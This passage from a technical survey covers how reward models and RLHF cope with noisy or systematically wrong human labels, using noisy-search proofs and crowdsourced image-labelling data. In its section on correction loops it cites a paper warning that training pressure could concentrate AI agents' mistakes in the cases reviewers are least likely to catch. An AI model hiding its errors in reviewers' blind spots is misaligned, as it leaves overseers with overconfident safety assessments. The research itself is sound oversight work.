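This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over the random flips. It works like Kearns's correction for random noise. The trained model's shortfall in reward is then at most of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2f), for n comparisons and d parameters. The proof assumes that f is known and below one half, that the model is log-linear, and that the comparisons cover the relevant responses well. Chowdhury and colleagues choose f by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise.

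A correct average rate can still make a hidden flaw worse. Suppose the sound response wins 38% of the votes, and the developer corrects for uniform noise of 8%, which is the true average in world C. The corrected share is

(0.38 − 0.08)/0.84 ≈ 36%,

and the fitted gap moves from −0.49 to −0.59, further from the truth. In general, the correction multiplies the vote's distance from one half by 1/(1 − 2f), so it strengthens whichever side already has the majority. With f at 20%, the corrected share falls to 30%. No value of f below one half can bring it above one half.

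An earlier variant, conservative DPO, adds the two losses with weights 1 − f and f instead of subtracting one from the other. This moves the vote towards one half, so with f at 8%, the 38% becomes about 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues show that this loss is biased under uniform noise. When a flaw is hidden, the bias happens to help a little because it makes the model less sure of the wrong answer, but it can't reverse the majority either.

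### Estimating where the errors fall

In *Robust Preference Optimization*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) let the flip rate differ between raters. Their method alternates between estimating the chance that each label is correct and retraining the language model with these chances as weights. Each estimate combines the model's current prediction with the rater's estimated reliability, which is then updated to the average of these chances over that rater's labels. They prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's predictions are perfectly calibrated and the rater's comparisons are not all exact ties. Adding the method to four existing training algorithms raised win rates by up to 7.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions.

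A hidden flaw in a response undermines the calibration that the proof requires. Suppose the language model has learned from the votes to give the sound response a 38% chance of being better, and a rater has an estimated reliability of 90%. The method gives the rater's label an 85% chance of being correct if the rater picks the sound response, and a 94% chance if the rater picks the flawed one. Over many comparisons, raters who catch the flaw lose influence to raters who miss it. Cao and colleagues define the truth as the raters' collective preference, so by their standard the raters who catch the flaw are mistaken.

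Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate f(x) for each comparison. They still assume that people's intentions follow the Bradley–Terry model, and attribute the flips to outside causes such as distraction or tampering. If p is the chance that an unflipped label would favour a given response, the chance that the recorded label favours it is

(1 − f(x)) · p + f(x) · (1 − p).

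A small model predicts f(x), the probability that the label is wrong, from the responses' lengths, their perplexity (how improbable the language model finds the text) and the gap between their estimated rewards. When f(x) exceeds one half, training can treat the label as evidence for the other response. In principle, this method could therefore correct for a hidden flaw, unlike any correction that uses a single error rate below one half.

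Xu and colleagues prove that training with accurate flip rates leads to the same solution as training with clean labels. They also prove that the estimated flip rates converge quickly, but only if the preference model is already accurate. A developer normally starts with neither accurate flip rates nor an accurate preference model. Replacing p with 1 − p and f(x) with 1 − f(x) leaves the formula unchanged, so a response that wins 38% of votes could be one that should always win but has 62% of its votes flipped, or one that should always lose but has 38% flipped. As with world C and its mirror image, a developer cannot tell from the votes which case is true. The method relies on flips depending on the chosen features, and its tests used simulated flips that depended on such features.

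Discarding suspicious labels avoids the need to estimate flip rates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelectiveRM, a method that matches labelled answers to the reward model's predictions for similar answers. A match gets a higher penalty if the answers differ in meaning or if the label differs from the prediction. SelectiveRM uses optimal transport to find the matching with the lowest total penalty, keeping a fixed fraction of the data and ignoring the rest. The best fraction is roughly the share of labels that are correct.

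Pan and colleagues prove that the reward model's true loss on the selected cases is at most the matching cost plus a term for the errors that remain among them. With artificially flipped labels, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on a safety dataset. These gains depend on wrong labels differing from the labels on similar answers. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail when errors resemble a systematic pattern. If 62% of raters miss the same flaw in many similar answers, the correct labels will differ from most of the others, and the method will tend to discard them.

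### Guarantees against arbitrary corruption

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) assumes the harsher kind of adversarial noise, in which an attacker who has seen the whole dataset may alter the labels, the responses or both in a fraction ε of the comparisons. Its guarantees therefore cover deliberate sabotage by raters as well as honest errors that fall where they do the most damage.

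Their basic method searches for the reward function that best explains a 1 − ε share of the comparisons. It alternates between picking the comparisons that best fit the current reward function and refitting the function to them. When the data cover fewer kinds of behaviour, the method also keeps other reward functions that fit nearly as well, and looks for a policy that performs well even under the least favourable of them.

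How much value the attacker can destroy depends on this coverage. If the comparisons vary enough along every feature, the bound on the loss is nearly proportional to ε, the corrupted share of the data. Under two weaker conditions, the bounds are of order √ε and ε^(1/4). Reducing ε to a sixteenth of its value would lower the three bounds by factors of roughly 16, 4 and 2. Collecting more data from the same source does not bring any of them to zero. The proofs also require rewards that are linear in known features, and uncorrupted labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

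The linear form lets correct labels on easy cases make up for wrong labels on hard ones, as long as both kinds of case depend on the same features. But a hidden flaw may have its own feature that appears in few comparisons, most of them mislabeled. The strongest guarantee requires a measure of coverage along the least-covered feature to be at least 5ε, and the bound worsens as that measure falls. A rare flaw that most raters miss can easily violate this requirement, even if few labels are wrong overall.

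### Modelling what raters believe

A rater who misses a flaw may have sound values but a false belief about the response. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting feedback according to what the rater thought had happened. They cite an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could count their approval as evidence that they valued grasping, not hovering.

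In Lang and Forré's mathematical version, each behaviour has features of various strengths, and a person assigns a value to each feature. The feedback is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly the person believes each feature is present. If the developer knows these beliefs, each piece of feedback gives a linear equation for the unknown values.

The equations may not have a unique solution. If the evaluators think they see a grasp in every video, we can infer from their feedback how much they value grasping, but not how much they value hovering. A second camera angle that exposed some of the failures would supply the missing equation. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the beliefs evaluators form across all the observations span the combinations of features that can occur. For hidden flaws, this generally requires evaluators to recognise the flaw in at least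 some cases, or its value to follow from features they do recognise.

The method needs a list of the features people care about and a model of what they believe after each observation. Lang and Forré regard an exact model as unrealistic and define a weaker requirement called covering. A covering model must be able to represent every set of values and feedback compatible with the person's actual beliefs. Its features can differ from the person's own if a linear translation connects the two sets and agrees with the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and does not test this.

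Raters can also see a behaviour accurately and misjudge what the system will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, so a rater who expects perfect driving will prefer it. If a car trained on that preference still makes steering errors, it may drive off the cliff. In the paper's human study, changing what participants believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

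Dandekar and colleagues replace the usual Bradley–Terry reward gap with the difference in how good the actions would be if the agent then behaved as the rater expects. In a simplified setting with noiseless preferences, misjudging the value of one action by δ causes a loss of at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before it. When γ is 0.99, this limit is 100 times δ. The ideal belief for a rater to hold about the agent's behavior is the one whose resulting labels produce the best trained agent. Finding it may require knowing in advance how the environment behaves and how the learning algorithm will respond to the labels.

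## Proofs about repeated correction

The guarantees so far assume the developer collects all labels in a single round. In iterative correction, each round of labels changes the system, which influences the cases people look at next. This process must end at the right rule if that rule is among the candidates, no correction ever rules it out, and people keep finding failures for as long as any remain. A single wrong label can rule out the right rule. Systematic errors also stop people from finding failures, because raters who misjudge a case will not report a failure on it.

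### Correction by elimination

The simplest way to learn from corrections is to keep a list of candidate rules and cross out every rule that disagrees with a label. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) describes the halving algorithm, in which the system follows the majority of the rules still on the list. When the system is corrected, that majority was wrong, so at least half of the remaining rules are crossed out. If the true rule is on the list and every label is right, a system with N candidates makes at most log₂ N mistakes (ten for 1,024 candidates), whatever order the cases arrive in.

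A developer who can choose which cases to ask about can find the right rule with ten questions in the following example. Suppose the developer orders 1,023 summaries of a document from least to most exaggerated, and the right rule accepts every summary up to some threshold and rejects the rest. The threshold has 1,024 possible positions. Asking whether summary 512 is acceptable halves the possibilities, and nine more questions that each halve the remainder leave only one.

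Suppose the true threshold is 300, so that summaries 1 to 300 are acceptable. A rater who wrongly accepts summary 512 eliminates every threshold below 512, including the right one. The other nine questions all concern summaries above 512, so even if the rater answers them correctly, the search ends at 512 and the resulting rule accepts 212 summaries that it should reject. The only sign of the error is that all nine answers were "no", which would happen about once in 512 searches if the remaining thresholds were equally likely. A mistake on the last question would move the threshold by only one place.

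If raters err 10% of the time, the chance of ten right answers in a row is only 35%. Errors can also break the halving algorithm. Littlestone and Warmuth point out that if no candidate rule fits all the labels, the algorithm eventually eliminates every rule and has none left to predict with.

### Repeating each question

An obvious remedy is to ask each question several times and act on the majority answer. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, proves that this works for general lists of rules if every repetition gets a fresh answer and the error rate stays below one half. To keep the whole search's chance of failure below 1%, it is enough to keep each of the ten questions below 0.1%. The bound for majority votes, exp(−2r(½ − η)²), then requires

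r = ln(1000) / (2(½ − η)²)

repeats per question. That is 22 repeats at an error rate of 10%, and 960 at 44%. The bound is cautious, and an exact calculation gives 9 and about 650. At 62%, where repetition backfires, the majority after 960 repeats has less than one chance in a trillion of being right.

These figures assume fresh errors. If a rater's errors are persistent, asking the same person 960 times gives the same answer every time, and the chance of completing the search correctly at a 10% error rate stays at 35%. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) studies errors that are persistent but independent from one comparison to the next, and aims only for an approximately correct order or position. If the developer asks about 22 neighbouring summaries instead of repeating one question 22 times, the search also finds only the threshold's approximate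 location, because some of those summaries may lie on the other side of it.

### Adjusting weights instead of eliminating rules

Repetition makes eliminating the true rule less likely, but a correction loop can also avoid eliminating rules altogether. In Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, every rule starts with a weight of one, and the system predicts the label whose rules have more total weight. When that prediction differs from the label the person gives, each rule that made the same prediction loses part of its weight, such as half, so no single wrong label can remove the true rule.

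The proof is short. At each disagreement, rules with at least half the total weight lose half of it, so the total falls by at least a quarter. A rule that disagrees with m labels in all still has a weight of at least (½)^m, and the total cannot be smaller than that. With 1,024 rules, the number of disagreements M must therefore satisfy

1,024 × (¾)^M ≥ (½)^m, so M ≤ 2.41 × (10 + m).

Caution raises the limit from ten mistakes to 24 when the labels are perfect. With 80 wrong labels in 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 217 disagreements with the labels.

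A threshold search can use weights in a similar way. In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) begin with equal weights on all positions and always ask about the point that divides the weight in half. If ε is the gap between the error rate and one half, each answer multiplies the weights on the side it favours by 1 + 2ε and those on the other side by 1 − 2ε. At an error rate of 44%, these factors are 1.12 and 0.88. The main term in their formula gives about 960 questions for the entire search, compared with 9,600 under the repetition bound, but the formula leaves out terms that matter for short lists. In their experiments with a gap of 0.1, the method used fewer questions than plain repetition on lists of 1,000 or more, and 2.3 times fewer on a list of a billion.

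### Corrections drift towards hard cases

Most of the questions in a search fall near the threshold, where cases are often hardest. Suppose the 100 summaries nearest the true threshold, numbers 251 to 350, are near ties on which raters err 44% of the time, and that raters err 4% of the time elsewhere. This is world B arranged in a line, with an average error rate of about 8%. If raters answer every question correctly, they judge summaries 512, 256, 384, 320, 288, 304, 296, 300, 302 and 301. Eight of these ten are near ties, so the average error rate over these questions is 36%. A developer who planned for 8% would repeat each question far too few times.

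Mistakes on near ties do limited damage, however. If raters answer correctly outside the band of near ties, the search must end between 250 and 350, even if every answer inside the band is wrong.

Course slides titled *Active Learning*, adapted from material by Sanjoy Dasgupta, call active learning "noise-seeking" because an active learner, an algorithm that chooses which cases people label, goes quickly to the boundary between yes and no. The slides add that a rule that does badly on the chosen cases may still be the best one overall. To avoid discarding the best rule, an algorithm by Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford discards a rule only when its lowest plausible error is higher than another rule's highest plausible error. For thresholds, if the rate ν at which the best rule disagrees with the labels is very small compared with the tolerated error ε, the number of labels required grows only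 with log(1/ε), as in a noiseless search. Otherwise it grows with (ν/ε)². At a disagreement rate of 8%, tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the number of labels required by 100.

Wrong labels are also more common among corrections when raters err at random, because raters correct the system only when they disagree with it. Suppose the system is wrong on 5% of cases and raters, independently, on 8%. Raters then report real failures on 4.6% of cases and false ones on 7.6%, so 62% of the reported failures are the raters' own mistakes. If the system's error rate falls to 1%, that share rises to 90%. Second opinions easily filter out these false reports if each rater's errors are random and independent of the others', but not if most raters make the same errors.

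### Raters who err or abstain near the boundary

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, analyse a threshold search with raters who become less reliable close to the threshold and may decline to answer. At a distance Δ from the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate among answers is at most

½(1 − C·Δ^β),

where C and β are constants that the algorithm does not need to know. The rate can reach one half at the threshold itself but never exceeds it. If raters seldom abstain, locating the threshold to within ε takes about 1/ε^(2β) questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. When β is 1, halving the tolerance therefore quadruples the number of questions.

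Their algorithm repeatedly asks about three points that divide the remaining interval into quarters. If the answers at an outer point lean clearly one way, it discards the quarter beyond that point. It can also discard that quarter if raters abstain clearly more often at the middle point than at the outer one, since more abstentions suggest the threshold is closer to the middle point. Each step leaves three quarters of the interval.

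Raters who abstain when unsure can greatly reduce the number of questions needed to find a threshold. Yan and colleagues compare a rater who guesses at random with probability 1 − Δ and a rater who abstains with the same probability, where both are otherwise right. To find the threshold within a tolerance ε, the search needs on the order of 1/ε² questions with the guesser and 1/ε with the abstainer. For a tolerance of one thousandth of the scale, that is on the order of a million questions versus a thousand. However, the abstention rate has to rise noticeably towards the threshold. If raters abstain equally often throughout a wide band, their abstentions don't show where in the band the threshold lies.

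Yan and colleagues remark that abstentions, unlike noisy labels, never mislead an algorithm. This holds because they assume that abstentions become more common closer to the true threshold. But people hesitate when they find a case doubtful, so raters who are mistaken about the threshold may hesitate most around the wrong one. Their abstentions would then lead the search to the wrong threshold as efficiently as accurate raters' abstentions would lead it to the true one.

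*Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) considers raters who abstain at an unknown rate, including those with a "knowledge blind spot". Its algorithms choose questions that should rule out many candidates even if raters sometimes abstain, and in experiments they did better than random selection and ordinary active learning. The method relies on raters to abstain in their blind spots, and has no abstentions to learn from if they answer confidently and wrongly instead.

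Gretta and Price assume less about the raters, only that the chance of a "yes" changes in one direction along the scale. They search for the place where that chance crosses a chosen level, such as one half, allowing an error of ε in the chance. One of their examples is a substance's LD50, the dose that kills half of a population. Suppose the share of raters who reject a summary rises by one percentage point per summary, from 0% at number 250 to 100% at number 350. With ε at 0.06, the search ends within about six places of number 300. Narrowing this to about one place takes roughly 36 times as many questions, since the number needed grows with 1/ε². The search finds the point where half the raters reject a summary, which is the true threshold only if the majority is right on both sides of it.

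### Cases in any order

After release, users decide what to ask, so a developer cannot always choose which failures to correct. Online learning is a good model of this. Cases arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. The system classifies each case, receives a label and updates.

Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online Learning*, prove a remarkably strong guarantee for bounded noise. If raters' error rate never exceeds η and the list of N rules contains the true one, there is an algorithm whose expected number of mistakes, measured against the truth, is at most

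ln N / (1 − 2√(η(1 − η))).

With 1,024 rules, that is about 17 mistakes if the limit on raters' error rate is 10%, and about 960 if it is 44%. The number does not grow with the number of cases. Over a million cases at the 10% limit, raters could make 100,000 mistakes while the system they correct makes about 17. The guarantee still holds if cases drift towards hard ones, because it allows the adversary to present only hard cases, as long as raters are right often enough on each one. But raters' errors must be drawn anew each time a case appears, because an adversary could otherwise keep returning to a case on which the rater always gives the same wrong answer.

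The guarantee also depends on the list being finite, or at least simple in a technical sense. On a continuous scale with no margin around the threshold, mistakes can go on forever even with perfect labels. An adversary can always present a case between the highest one accepted so far and the lowest one rejected, then declare the system's verdict wrong, and some threshold will still fit all the labels. These mistakes get closer and closer to the boundary, so they matter less and less if cases near the boundary are near ties.

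For large families of rules, the algorithm of Ben-David and colleagues may take too long to run. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, give the first efficient method for halfspaces under bounded noise to beat random guessing in this setting. Over T rounds, with a margin γ, it disagrees with at most

ηT + O(T^(3/4)/γ)

labels. The system's average disagreement rate therefore falls towards η or lower. If every case has the same error rate η, only the true rule disagrees that seldom, so the share of real mistakes goes to zero. If η is only an upper limit, the theorem leaves the same gap as for fixed data, and in world B the system could stay between 8% and 44% forever.

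The extra term also shrinks slowly. With a margin of 0.1 and constants ignored, it takes 1.6 billion rounds for its contribution to fall below 5 percentage points per round. An efficient algorithm can also get stuck, because an adversary can choose cases very close to the system's current boundary, where the usual penalty barely changes the rule. Diakonikolas and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the penalty according to the distance from that boundary.

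They extend the method to a setting like a released product, where the system picks one of k responses and sees a rating only for that one. It occasionally picks at random to learn about the others. If a better response always has an expected rating at least Δ higher than a worse one, the system eventually gains at least (1 − 1/k)Δ per round over random choice. With two responses and a lead of 12 percentage points in approval, the gain is at least 6 points. Near ties make Δ very small, and a hidden flaw that raises a response's ratings violates the assumption.

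### Searching with a liar

*Three Thresholds for a Liar* (Spencer and Winkler, 1992) limits only the total share of wrong answers, as in adversarial noise. In its version of Twenty Questions, the person answering may lie in up to a fraction r of the answers, and the questioner must identify one of n objects with certainty. The largest fraction of lies the questioner can overcome depends on the rules.

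If the share of lies must stay at or below r throughout the game, the questioner can win whenever r is below one half. If only the final share has to meet this condition, the threshold falls to one third, because the liar can save up lies and use them together. If the liar also sees all the questions before answering any, it falls to one quarter. Below these thresholds, the questioner can win with a number of questions proportional to log n. Above them, the questioner cannot win.

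Three objects are enough to show why the limit is one third of the answers when only the total number of lies is restricted. Any useful question separates one object from the other two, and the liar gives the answer that fits the two. Each answer is therefore a lie only if the remaining object is the correct one. The questioner can rule out an object once more than a third of all the answers count as lies against it, but the liar still has enough lies left to keep both of the others possible until the end.

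Correcting in rounds has the advantage that later questions can adapt to earlier answers, which raises the tolerable share of lies from one quarter to one third. But the questioner in the game may ask about any set of objects, while a developer can only show raters individual cases. Only summaries 301 to 400 can help decide between thresholds of 300 and 400, because the two rules agree on all the others. If most raters are wrong on those 100 summaries, being right on the other 923 does not help. The liar also eventually runs out of lies, whereas a systematic error can recur every time the question is asked.

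### Where the loop ends

A loop of correction can end in the four ways listed below.

| Outcome | What produces it | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | Fresh errors, always below a limit under one half, and updates that accumulate evidence | Reported failures die away |
| Somewhere in the hard band | Error rates close to one half near the boundary, or persistent errors that are independent between cases | Raters split almost evenly, or contradict each other on neighbouring cases |
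| Endless cycling | Labels that depend on the system's latest output, or updates that follow only the latest label | Complaints continue and often reverse |
| The raters' own mistaken rule | A majority-wrong region | Reported failures die away |

A system choosing between just two rules can cycle endlessly if the labels may depend on its prediction, according to an observation by Thomas Cover that Ben-David and colleagues cite. Suppose one rule always gives short answers and the other long ones, and users ask for more detail after every short answer and for brevity after every long one. The system is then wrong every time, although sticking to one of the two rules would have satisfied at least half the requests. Proofs in online learning usually exclude this case by requiring each label to be fixed before the prediction is revealed. Fresh errors can also cause cycling if the system simply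 adopts the latest verdict. If two answers are nearly tied and raters err 44% of the time, two successive raters disagree 49% of the time, so the system would change its answer about every second round.

When the summaries in World C are arranged in a line, repeated correction settles on the raters' mistaken rule. The true threshold is again 300, but summaries 301 to 400 exaggerate in a way that 62% of raters miss. Raters err 2% of the time on the rest. A developer asks a large panel each question and follows the majority. The panel correctly rejects 512 and accepts 256, then wrongly accepts 384. It correctly rejects 448 and 416, wrongly accepts 400, and correctly rejects the last four. The search ends at 400 rather than 300, although only two of the ten answers were wrong.

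To the developer, this looks like success, since large panels agree with the final rule on every summary and report no failures. Fresh labels from individual raters also seem to confirm the result, because they fit the final rule better than the true one, as they do with fixed data. If the developer had started with the true threshold, the panels would have reported 100 failures and the loop would have moved away from it.

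More sophisticated updates do not help. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that, for any labels, a randomised algorithm can keep its expected disagreements over T rounds within √(½ · ln N · T) of those of the best rule on the list. For 1,024 rules and a million rounds, that margin is about 0.19 percentage points. On summaries drawn evenly from the whole line, the true rule disagrees with the labels about 2.4 points more often than the raters' rule does. Since matching the labels more closely means getting more of the hard summaries wrong, an algorithm that meets this guarantee can be right on only about 8% of them, on average over the million rounds.

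*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar danger in alignment research done by AI agents, where systematic errors that reviewers miss can lead to overconfident safety assessments. The paper also warns that training pressure could concentrate the agents' mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. This would move an even larger share of cases into the majority-wrong region.

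### Abstention, error allowances and independent checks

Letting raters abstain can correct a wrong majority or enlarge it, depending on who abstains. Of every 100 raters in world C, 62 wrongly accept a hard summary and 38 rightly reject it. If 31 of the 62 abstain because they are unsure, the remaining votes are 38 to 31 for rejecting the summary. The majority becomes correct once more than 24 of the 62 abstain. But the unsure raters may instead be among the 38, having noticed something odd that they could not explain. If 19 of the 38 abstain, 77% of the remaining votes are wrong, up from 62%.

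A developer can also allow for a certain number of wrong verdicts without knowing which ones are wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, applies this idea to debate, in which one AI system argues for a claim, another argues against it, and people answer the questions on which the argument depends. According to the post, more sampling can average out noise, but overcoming a systematic error requires different questions. It proposes letting the opposing debater overrule people's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters are strong enough, a claim then wins only if some argument for it would survive errors in any set of answers up to that fraction.

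In the threshold example, allowing for 100 wrong panel verdicts would make every threshold from 300 to 500 possible. The developer could trust the panel's verdicts up to 300 and above 500, but would have to leave the 200 summaries in between undecided. The true threshold would no longer be ruled out, though the developer still couldn't identify it. The allowance can also be too large. A commenter on the post objects that the answers relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of the answers to all possible questions, so the opponent could overrule every relevant answer.

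The post also raises the question of whether to measure ε on the natural distribution of questions or on the one that trained debaters induce. Trained debaters may concentrate their questions on hard cases, as the search among near ties did, so an allowance based on ordinary questions may be far too small.

An independent check adds a judgment whose errors do not follow the raters', which the loop lacks. In the world C example, one reliable verdict on summary 400 would show that the final threshold is wrong, and repeating the ten-question search with reliable verdicts would find the right one. If the developer doesn't know where to look and checks summaries at random, 44 checks give a 99% chance of including at least one of the hard summaries. If the majority were wrong on only 1% of cases, the same chance would take about 460 checks.

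The checker can make mistakes, provided they are independent from one check to the next and it is right more often than wrong on the hard cases. At an error rate of 30%, under the majority bound, it takes 87 independent verdicts to bring the chance of a wrong decision on one case below 0.1%.

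## Measurements of where human raters go wrong

The proofs show what follows from each pattern of errors, but finding out which pattern people produce requires measurement. Measuring η(x), the error rate on case x, requires a trusted answer to compare with the raters' answers, and enough raters on each case to distinguish a hard case from chance mistakes. Preference data usually lack both. The most detailed evidence comes from image classification, where people name the object in a photograph and researchers usually know what it is.

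What researchers can learn depends on how many labels they collect for each case and whether they have a trusted answer.

| Labels collected | What they can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| One per case, with a trusted answer | The average error rate for each kind of case | How errors are spread among cases of the same kind |
| Three per case, with a trusted answer | Whether errors gather on the same cases | Whether a given case has an error rate above one half |
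| About fifty per case, with a trusted answer | The approximate error rate on each case | How a different pool of raters would do |
| Several per case, without a trusted answer | Where raters disagree | Who is right |
| Repeated answers from one rater | How much of that rater's error is fresh | Mistakes the rater makes every time |

### Three labels per image

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs, each showing one of ten things, such as a cat, a deer or a truck. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has labels from three workers for every image. The 747 workers earned three cents per ten images, with a two-minute limit, and those who did the most work shared a bonus. Wei and colleagues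 rejected workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, but did not use the known labels to screen anyone.

The first, second and third labels are wrong on 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64% of images, an average of 17.7%. A majority vote, with a random pick when all three labels differ, lowers the error rate to 9.03%. At least one of the three labels is wrong on 40.21% of images.

These figures are enough to test random noise. If every label independently had a 17.7% chance of being wrong, at least one of the three would be wrong on

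1 − 0.823³ ≈ 44%

of images, and two or more would be wrong on

3 × 0.177² × 0.823 + 0.177³ ≈ 8.3%.

The vote can't be wrong more often than that, because two correct labels always outvote a wrong one. In the actual data, fewer images have at least one wrong label than random noise would produce, yet the vote is wrong more often. The wrong labels must therefore be concentrated on the same images, and with 50,000 images the differences are far too large to be chance.

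Wei and colleagues collected the labels in ten batches of 5,000 images and reported the error rates for each, so readers can repeat the calculation separately for the cleanest and noisiest batches.

| Images | Average error of one label | At least one label wrong: random noise / actual | Vote wrong: most under random noise / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.7% | 44.2% / 40.2% | 8.3% / 9.0% |
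| Cleanest batch | 13.3% | 34.9% / 30.4% | 4.9% / 7.1% |
| Noisiest batch | 25.1% | 57.9% / 59.4% | 15.7% / 10.8% |

Errors cluster most clearly in the cleanest batch, so differences between batches don't explain the overall result. The noisiest batch shows no clustering, and Wei and colleagues suspect that more workers submitted careless or malicious answers there. A careless worker gives each of ten images one bad label. The other two workers usually label those images correctly, so the errors are spread out and the vote removes most of them.

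Three labels per image aren't enough to determine how high the error rate is on the confusing images. Suppose raters are wrong 44% of the time on a fifth of the images and 11% of the time on the rest. At least one label would then be wrong on 40.1% of images, and two or more on 10.9%. If raters are instead wrong 62% of the time on 9% of the images and 13.3% of the time on the rest, the figures are 40.2% and 10.5%. The vote's error rate is a little lower than 10.5% because a random pick among three different labels is sometimes right. Both populations fit CIFAR-10N, but only the first satisfies bounded noise.

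With ten possible labels and an error rate above one half, the most common label is wrong only if the mistaken raters tend to choose the same wrong label. In CIFAR-10N they often do, because raters mostly confuse similar classes, such as trucks and automobiles.

### Testing whether errors depend on the image

The calculation above rules out one error rate for all images, but not class-conditional noise, which has a separate rate for each class. If cats were harder to recognise than ships, raters would make more errors on cats even if every cat were equally hard. Wei and colleagues tested this possibility with a neural network trained on the correct labels. The network represents each image as a list of numbers, with similar images close together, and a standard algorithm uses these lists to divide each class, such as deer, into five clusters of similar-looking images.

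Wei and colleagues counted how often workers chose each of the ten labels in each cluster. They then generated artificial labels with the same average confusion rates for the class as a whole, and counted them the same way. Under class-conditional noise, the human and artificial counts for a cluster should differ only by chance. To measure the chance difference, they compared two sets of artificial counts, with the clustering redone on slightly altered images, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

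The human counts differed from the artificial ones much more than the artificial counts differed from each other, with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. This p-value probably overstates the evidence because the ten repetitions reuse the same human labels, but the difference is also significant in nine of the ten classes when each is tested separately, all except automobiles.

The test therefore rejects both random noise and class-conditional noise for these labels. It does not show whether any error rate exceeds one half, because bounded noise also allows some groups of deer to be harder to label than others.

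### Classes whose most common label is wrong

Wei and colleagues also relabelled CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes and 500 training images in each. In a trial, workers took five or six minutes per image to choose among 100 labels, so in the final version they first picked one of 20 broad groups, such as "trees" or "small mammals", and then a class within it. They could view example photographs of every class. Only one worker labelled each image. In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-100N, 25.6% of the group labels and 40.2% of the class labels are wrong.

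For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the label workers chose most often is wrong. They used "streetcar" only about 200 times in the whole dataset, so they recognised at most about 40% of the 500 streetcars.

These are averages over a class, and with one label per image they don't give the error rate on any particular image. Workers might be wrong at a similar rate on every shrew, or nearly always right on some shrews and nearly always wrong on others. But if workers choose some wrong label more often than "shrew" over the whole class, they must be more likely to choose that label than "shrew" on at least one image. So unless the wrong label's lead is a sampling fluke, these three classes contain part of a majority-wrong region, of unknown size.

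In the trial, Wei and colleagues found that combining three workers' labels reduced errors less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which is another hint that workers share mistakes. They attribute many of the errors to workers lacking background knowledge, since few people can tell the kinds of tree apart or know which sea animals are mammals.

Errors depend on the image less uniformly here than in CIFAR-10N. The clustering test again rejects class-conditional noise for the dataset as a whole (p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶), but only about half the classes show a significant difference when tested individually. Wei and colleagues conclude that errors in the other half may depend on the class alone. Those errors may instead depend on the image too weakly for the test to detect, because each cluster has only about 100 labels.

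### About fifty labels per image

CIFAR-10H has enough labels per image to estimate individual error rates. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, about 51 per image. Participants had a practice phase and no time limit. An obvious image appeared after every 20 trials to check attention, and the researchers removed the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks.

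About 5% of individual labels in CIFAR-10H are wrong, according to Wei and colleagues. If every image had that error rate, 51 independent raters would all be right on only about 7% of images (0.95⁵¹). Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found that the raters were unanimous on 35.7%, so the errors are concentrated on the remaining images. The mistakes also follow a pattern, as raters confuse deer with horses and cats with dogs.

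Hard images can also be recognised by how long people spend on them and how much raters agree about them. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that both measures correlate strongly with human accuracy. The correlation with agreement is partly built in, because when nearly all raters are right, most of them necessarily agree. Time is the more independent measure, and its correlation with accuracy suggests that people make more mistakes on images they find difficult.

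Few of these difficult images seem to mislead a majority of raters. *CROWDLAB* (Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller, 2022) found that the majority vote of about 50 raters is highly accurate when compared with the original CIFAR-10 labels. The paper also built a harder subset, starting with the 25 least accurate raters and adding others only until every image had at least one label. Many of the majority labels in this subset are wrong, but often because the "majority" is a single person. More raters can fix that kind of error, but not the confusion over shrews.

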